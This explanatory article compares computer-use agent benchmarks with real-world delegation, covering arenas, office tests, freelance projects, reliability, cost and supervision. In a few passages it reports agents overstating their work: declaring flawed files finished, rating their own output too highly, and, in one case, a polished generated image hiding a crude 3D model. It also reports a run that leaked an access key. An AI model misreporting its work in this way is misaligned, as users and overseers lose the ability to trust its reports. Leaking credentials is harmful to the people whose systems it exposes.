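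Simular reports that Sai achieved a partial score of 77.3% and a completion rate of 41.7% on OSWorld 2.1, a later release, at a cost of $14.34 per task. It describes Sai as level with Claude Opus 5, which it lists at 77.67%. That figure matches the Snorkel AI result that appears to leave out some tasks, and Opus 5 scored lower in other tests. Sai may be somewhat ahead of Opus 5, but the releases and test conditions differ too much to be sure.

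## How far benchmark scores carry over to real use

In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported on a UC Berkeley benchmark on which agents completed about a quarter of the work. Five months later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) that the best models scored 98% on tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The tests used different tasks, so both results can be right. Someone who wants to know whether an agent could do a particular job has to decide which test is more like that job.

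For a benchmark score to predict performance in real use, the tasks should be ones that people would delegate, and the agent should work through the same interface in both settings. The scoring should penalise the mistakes that a user would mind and no others. Users should also give the agent about as much supervision, time and money as the testers did. Benchmarks usually meet only some of these conditions.

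### Tasks that users chose

Benchmark designers choose tasks that they can set up and score, whereas *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users choose the tasks. A user picks a Windows or Ubuntu desktop in the cloud, opens files or websites on it and types a request. Two anonymous agents carry out the request on identical machines. The user watches both recordings, marks whether each agent got the task right, and votes for the better one or a tie.

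The team collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing duplicates, off-topic requests and the weakest agents. The platform had 1,058 users, 821 of them paid crowd workers. When three people independently labelled the same 100 recordings, their agreement on correctness was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The votes give each agent an Elo score *E*, as in chess. The predicted chance that a user prefers agent A to agent B is

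P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_B − *E*_A)/400))

Users prefer the higher-rated agent about 54% of the time when it leads by 27 points, and about 67% of the time when it leads by 124 points. The table shows the top eight of the 12 agents.

| Agent | Elo score | Votes | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
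| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |

Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals" compared with fixed benchmarks, which seems too strong for OSWorld. The paper includes OSWorld ranks for five of these agents, and Claude Sonnet 4 came first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last on both OSWorld and the arena. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 ranked second on OSWorld. Among the same five in the arena, it ranked fourth in the paper's comparison of ranks but third on the paper's leaderboard. Going by the leaderboard, the only change is that UI-TARS-1.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

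Users' preferences differed more from the rankings on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two benchmarks that run on live websites. On both benchmarks, OpenAI's Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 took the first two places, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came third of four. In the arena, users preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet to both Operator and UI-TARS-1.5. Testing on live websites wasn't enough to reproduce users' preferences, although the arena also included desktop programs, which could account for part of the difference.

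The clearest reversal involves CoAct-1, which can write code and call software functions as well as click. It scored about 60% on OSWorld-Verified, some 16 points more than Claude Sonnet 4, which had a smaller step budget. In the arena, CoAct-1's rate of correct results was about 10 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4's. CoAct-1's rate is based on only 110 votes and could easily be nine points higher or lower, so the two agents may have been close, but CoAct-1 very probably didn't keep its 16-point lead.

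Wang and colleagues give two reasons. CoAct-1 used code on tasks where clicking would have worked better, and its tools sometimes failed without anything showing on the screen. It did well on technical requests such as debugging. Its successful runs averaged only about three steps, which suggests that it solved some narrow problems efficiently and had trouble with the rest.

A change in the mix of tasks can reverse a ranking, even if neither agent's abilities change. For example, agent A might complete 90% of technical tasks and 30% of general ones, while agent B completes 60% and 55%. On a benchmark where 80% of tasks are technical, A would score 78% and B 59%. If only 20% of users' requests were technical, A would complete 42% of all requests and B 56%. OSWorld leans towards the technical tasks that suit A, since Epoch AI found that a terminal or a short script could do much of the work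 in nearly half its tasks.

To test how the mix of tasks affected the ranking, Wang and colleagues split 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on both sets, so the mix changed the middle of the ranking more than the top.

The users' requests were also vaguer than benchmark instructions. They averaged about 17 words and often had no single correct answer. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more comparisons than those that asked none or many. This is only a correlation, because better agents may ask better questions and also win for other reasons. OSWorld-Verified has no user to ask, so it can't measure how well an agent asks questions.

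Wang and colleagues also saw agents lose track of information in repetitive work, such as converting several files or compiling statistics for a whole sports season. They say that even Claude Sonnet 4 did this often, but they don't give a rate. All 12 agents date from 2025 or earlier, so these rankings are little help in choosing an agent now. The effect of the task mix should stay relevant longer, since it doesn't depend on which agents are compared.

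### Short office jobs in real software

The Artificial Analysis test is much more recent and nearly meets the condition about interfaces. Its agents work in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, with files in a real OneDrive folder. They see only screenshots and can only click, type and use the browser. Each of the 52 tasks has a short brief and input files, and most allow 120 turns. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

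GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. Most of the points the leading models lost were on two tasks that require following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Astra 99.9%. The scoring gives partial credit, but scores this high mean that nearly every file was entirely correct.

Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, including revising a task until some model failed it. None produced fair tasks that separated the top models by how well they used the browser. A company can probably expect results close to these for short, fully specified edits to Office files, since its staff would use the same software.

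The office results are consistent with Claude Fable 5.1 finishing only 41.7% of OSWorld 2.0. The office briefs contain or point to what the agent needs, while much of the difficulty in OSWorld 2.0 comes from finding facts in old records and noticing changes. If anything, the office results support *OSWorld 2.0*'s claim that agents no longer fail mainly at operating the interface.

The remaining mistakes are hard for a user to find. Across all the tested models, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them (87%) the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations. The prompt told agents to finish once they believed the work was complete, and most of them probably did believe it. An agent that reads 1,380 as 1,330, for example, has no reason to warn the user. Misread values like this caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points in the seven models that Artificial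 Analysis audited.

A user learns little from an agent's statement that it has finished. If an agent scores 98%, many users would accept the occasional wrong cell in an internal spreadsheet, but a payroll clerk would have to check every figure because neither the file nor the agent's report shows which ones are wrong.

### Getting it right every time

Someone who gives an agent the same job every week needs it to succeed repeatedly. If task *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ on each attempt, and attempts at one task are independent, the share of tasks that succeed *k* times in a row is

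pass^*k* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ^*k*

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k* with τ-bench to measure how often an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task gets eight out of eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is also 90%. For a given average *p*, pass^*k* must lie between *p*^*k* and *p*.

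The table shows three agents with the same 90% average.

| Pattern of failures | Right eight times out of eight | Right at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% | Almost 100% |
| 5% of tasks always fail, and the rest succeed 94.7% of the time | 62% | 95% |
| 10% of tasks always fail, and the rest always succeed | 90% | 90% |

Real agents seem to fall in between. For four of the models in the office test, including GPT-6.1 Terra, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. Artificial Analysis concludes that retrying doesn't help much. It may still help with the remaining 46% to 71% of the losses, but only if there is a way to tell which attempt was right.

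Consistent failures are easier for a user to manage than random ones. A person who sees an agent misread the same chart every month can stop giving it that chart, but when failures are random, a correct result last month doesn't guarantee one this month. For eight different jobs picked at random, the pattern of failures makes no difference. An agent with a 90% average gets all eight right 43% of the time in every row of the table.

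For OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reports an average over several runs. Readers can't tell from an average which of these patterns an agent has, but they could tell from the number of successes on each task.

### Waiting and paying

Most benchmarks don't count an agent's speed in its score, so scores in 2025 didn't show how slow agents could be. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2, an open-source system running on GPT-4.1, on 37 OSWorld tasks. The agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person under 30 seconds. It took more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder.

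Calls to a large model to plan the next action and review the last one took 75% to 94% of the time. Each call included the history of all previous steps, so steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones. Clicking and taking screenshots took very little time.

The researchers also wrote out the actions a human would take for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and compared 16 agents with them. The leading agents used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best agent completed 42.5% of tasks but scored 17.4% on the strictest measure, which took efficiency into account.

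Newer models are far quicker on short tasks. Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6 Astra at 1.5 minutes per office task, GPT-6.1 Terra at 1.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 7.8. MiMo-V2.6-Pro takes about an hour. These times are the number of tokens a model writes divided by its writing speed. They leave out page loading and other delays, so a user would wait somewhat longer. OpenAI's simulations suggest that Astra is also faster than a person on long tasks.

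It isn't clear how much users mind waiting. When both agents in a Computer Agent Arena comparison had done the task correctly, raters didn't consistently prefer the faster one. But a paid rater comparing two recordings has less reason to be impatient than someone who needs a document for a meeting.

Costs have also fallen, and they depend heavily on the model and the interface. The table shows the cost of one attempt at an office task.

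| Model | In the browser | With code tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

The top models also scored two to three points higher with code tools than with a browser. The saving was larger on a second set of 25 banking tasks, which have a median of ten source files and allow 350 to 900 turns. On those tasks, code tools cost about 80% less than the browser for Terra and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna. A company that can give an agent direct access to its files may therefore get better value than a screen-only benchmark suggests, but one whose software can only be used through a browser will pay the higher cost.

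OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* also reports lower costs for the model, at about nine times less per task than Claude Opus 5.5 on Agents' Last Exam, with both at maximum effort. The gap in the office test was about 17 times. An OpenAI customer story, *Asana cuts model costs 76x in browser tests with GPT-6.1 Sol*, describes a browser agent at Asana, which makes work-management software. After engineers used GPT-6 Astra to find waste in the agent's workflow, the average model cost fell to $0.47 per run, which implies about $36 before, and runs became five times faster. These are a vendor's figures from tests, and they combine the effects of a new model and a reworked harness, but they show how much of an agent's cost can come from its design.

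For short tasks, cost and delay are no longer good reasons to dismiss a high score. On long tasks, the cost of the model may matter less than the cost of having a person check the result.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most benchmarks to the standard a customer would apply. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from finished freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, which together were worth more than $140,000 and took over 6,000 hours. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, by Scale AI's figures. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring remade with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement to match a recorded voice.

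Human evaluators compare the agent's files with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher rates in July 2026. The table lists these rates beside the same models' scores on the two OSWorld benchmarks.

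| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, completed | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 36.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 13.0% | 6.3% |

The short benchmark would have been a poor guide here. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 2.5 points apart on it, but Fable 5 matched the professional nearly twice as often. OSWorld 2.0 was a better guide. It ranked the three models in the right order, and each model's completion rate was a little over twice its automation rate. This is encouraging, but a random ranking of three models would be right one time in six. Fable 5's OSWorld 2.0 score also comes from a later, partly repaired release.

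Fable 5 had the advantage of a larger budget than the others, $150 per project instead of $50, because its tokens cost more. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an earlier version of the results, US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects. Its rate at that point was 16.1%, or 14.6% if the missing projects are all counted as failures. Even the lower figure is well above Opus 4.8's.

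All three models also worked in a loop with a critic, a second agent that opened the files and compared them with the client's brief. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results, because the working agents tended to rate their own work too highly. Some of the increase since October therefore comes from better harnesses and larger budgets.

In July, using Fable 5 for these projects still looked uneconomical. If every project had used its full budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average price of about $580 for human work. The true cost was lower, since the Center set the budgets so that few projects would reach them. But someone also has to review six or seven deliverables to find each acceptable one.

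Checking an agent's work takes skill. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model and an attractive picture made with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied.

The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where its average was roughly right. For GPT-5.5, the judge gave an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human grading, and for Opus 4.8 its rate was more than double the human one. It still ranked the models correctly. A model judge can therefore be accurate when its makers test it but score too high later, when newer models produce work that looks more finished.

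Unlike in OSWorld 2.0, agents' success on the freelance projects didn't fall as the human working time rose, and may have risen slightly, so the Center doesn't use time horizons like METR's. Music transcription can be quick for a professional but beyond an agent, while an agent may take minutes to do digital painting that takes a person hours. Success rates were only 6% to 16%, so a moderate decline would be hard to detect. Still, a manager probably shouldn't assume that a job suits an agent because it is short.

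The index also includes a lot of 3D modelling, video and design work, which a client can reject for looking amateurish. An agent that fails at this work might still process expense claims well.

### Work inside an organisation

Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the organisation does regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they expect of staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% of the marks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered six models and 11 tasks, and they give its verdict as "not yet".

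*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) added those two newer models to the comparison. None of the six models compared met the standard for an employee. This result resembles the gap between partial scores and completion on OSWorld 2.0. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a narrow sample, but the people marking the work knew exactly what they needed from it, which is rare in a benchmark.

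ORGWorld, a benchmark from December 2026, comes closer to testing for lost constraints and missed information, because agents have to follow an organisation's rules while their responsibilities change. They work through simulated nine-hour workdays without constant direction from a person. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

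Fable 5.2's result is the best sign so far that a current model can keep to rules through a long and changing job, though the model still failed about three days in ten. Scores differ much more between models here than on short benchmarks, where many models score over 80%. A buyer who chose a model by its score on short tasks could easily end up with one that fails most of a day's work.

### Damage outside the score

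Benchmarks run agents on disposable machines, and most scores ignore anything that happens there apart from the task. *OSWorld 2.0* partly corrects for this with separate safety reports on runs that involve sensitive actions, such as the run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked an access key, but these reports don't change the score.

These failures could do more harm outside the test. The harness resets the machine after each run, so the leaked key did no harm. On a real code-sharing site, anyone who found the key could use it until the owner noticed and cancelled it. The agent that filled its disk with downloads ruined only its own run, but a full disk on someone's work computer could stop other programs from saving files.

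A benchmark of ordinary size can't show that such accidents are rare. If an agent ran 108 tasks without causing any damage, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7% with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/108)). At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a week would have about 27 accidents a week. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without damage.

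Accident rates can also rise with completion scores. A more capable agent finishes more tasks, so it more often reaches the point of uploading, sending or deleting something than an agent that gets stuck on the first form. Levy and colleagues similarly explained that WebVoyager lost little of its score to policy violations because it seldom got far enough to commit them.

### With a person watching

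Benchmarks probably overstate how useful agents are. Hong and colleagues note that designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Real requests are also vaguer than benchmark instructions, and most scores leave out side effects. Some agents can score 86% on short desktop tasks but match a professional on only one freelance project in six.

Benchmark scores may also understate how well an agent does in real use, because benchmarks usually leave the agent alone until it stops. A person supervising it could point out that the budget had changed, or correct a single wrong form field that would fail the whole task under binary scoring. Users also choose what to delegate. Once they learn that an agent handles invoices well and video badly, they will give it invoices, and its success rate in use will be higher than its average on a benchmark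 that contains both.

Both effects are real, and their balance depends on how long it takes a person to check and repair the work. Suppose it takes *b* minutes to write the instruction, *v* minutes to check the result and *r* minutes to repair a failed attempt. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, then

expected human time = *b* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*r*

Delegating a task saves time if instructing the agent, checking its work and repairing its failures take less time than doing the task alone. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person 96 minutes, and Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of tasks. If the instruction takes five minutes, checking takes 15 and a typical repair takes 30, the user spends about 37 minutes on average and saves almost an hour. With the same completion rate, if checking takes 40 minutes and a failure means redoing the whole task, the user spends about 101 minutes, which is longer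 than doing it without the agent.

If the agent in the second case reliably reported its own failures, the user could skip the 40 minutes of checking and redo only the flagged tasks, for an expected total of about 61 minutes. Users can't yet work this way, because agents in the office test flagged about one flawed result in eight.

Benchmark scores therefore probably understate how useful current agents are for short, well-specified jobs that a person can check quickly. The scores, particularly partial scores, seem most likely to overstate usefulness on long jobs that nobody watches. For long jobs with some supervision, which may be the most common use, the published scores leave out the two numbers that matter most, *v* and *r*. Researchers could measure them by giving finished runs to people who know the job and timing how long they take to find and fix what is wrong.
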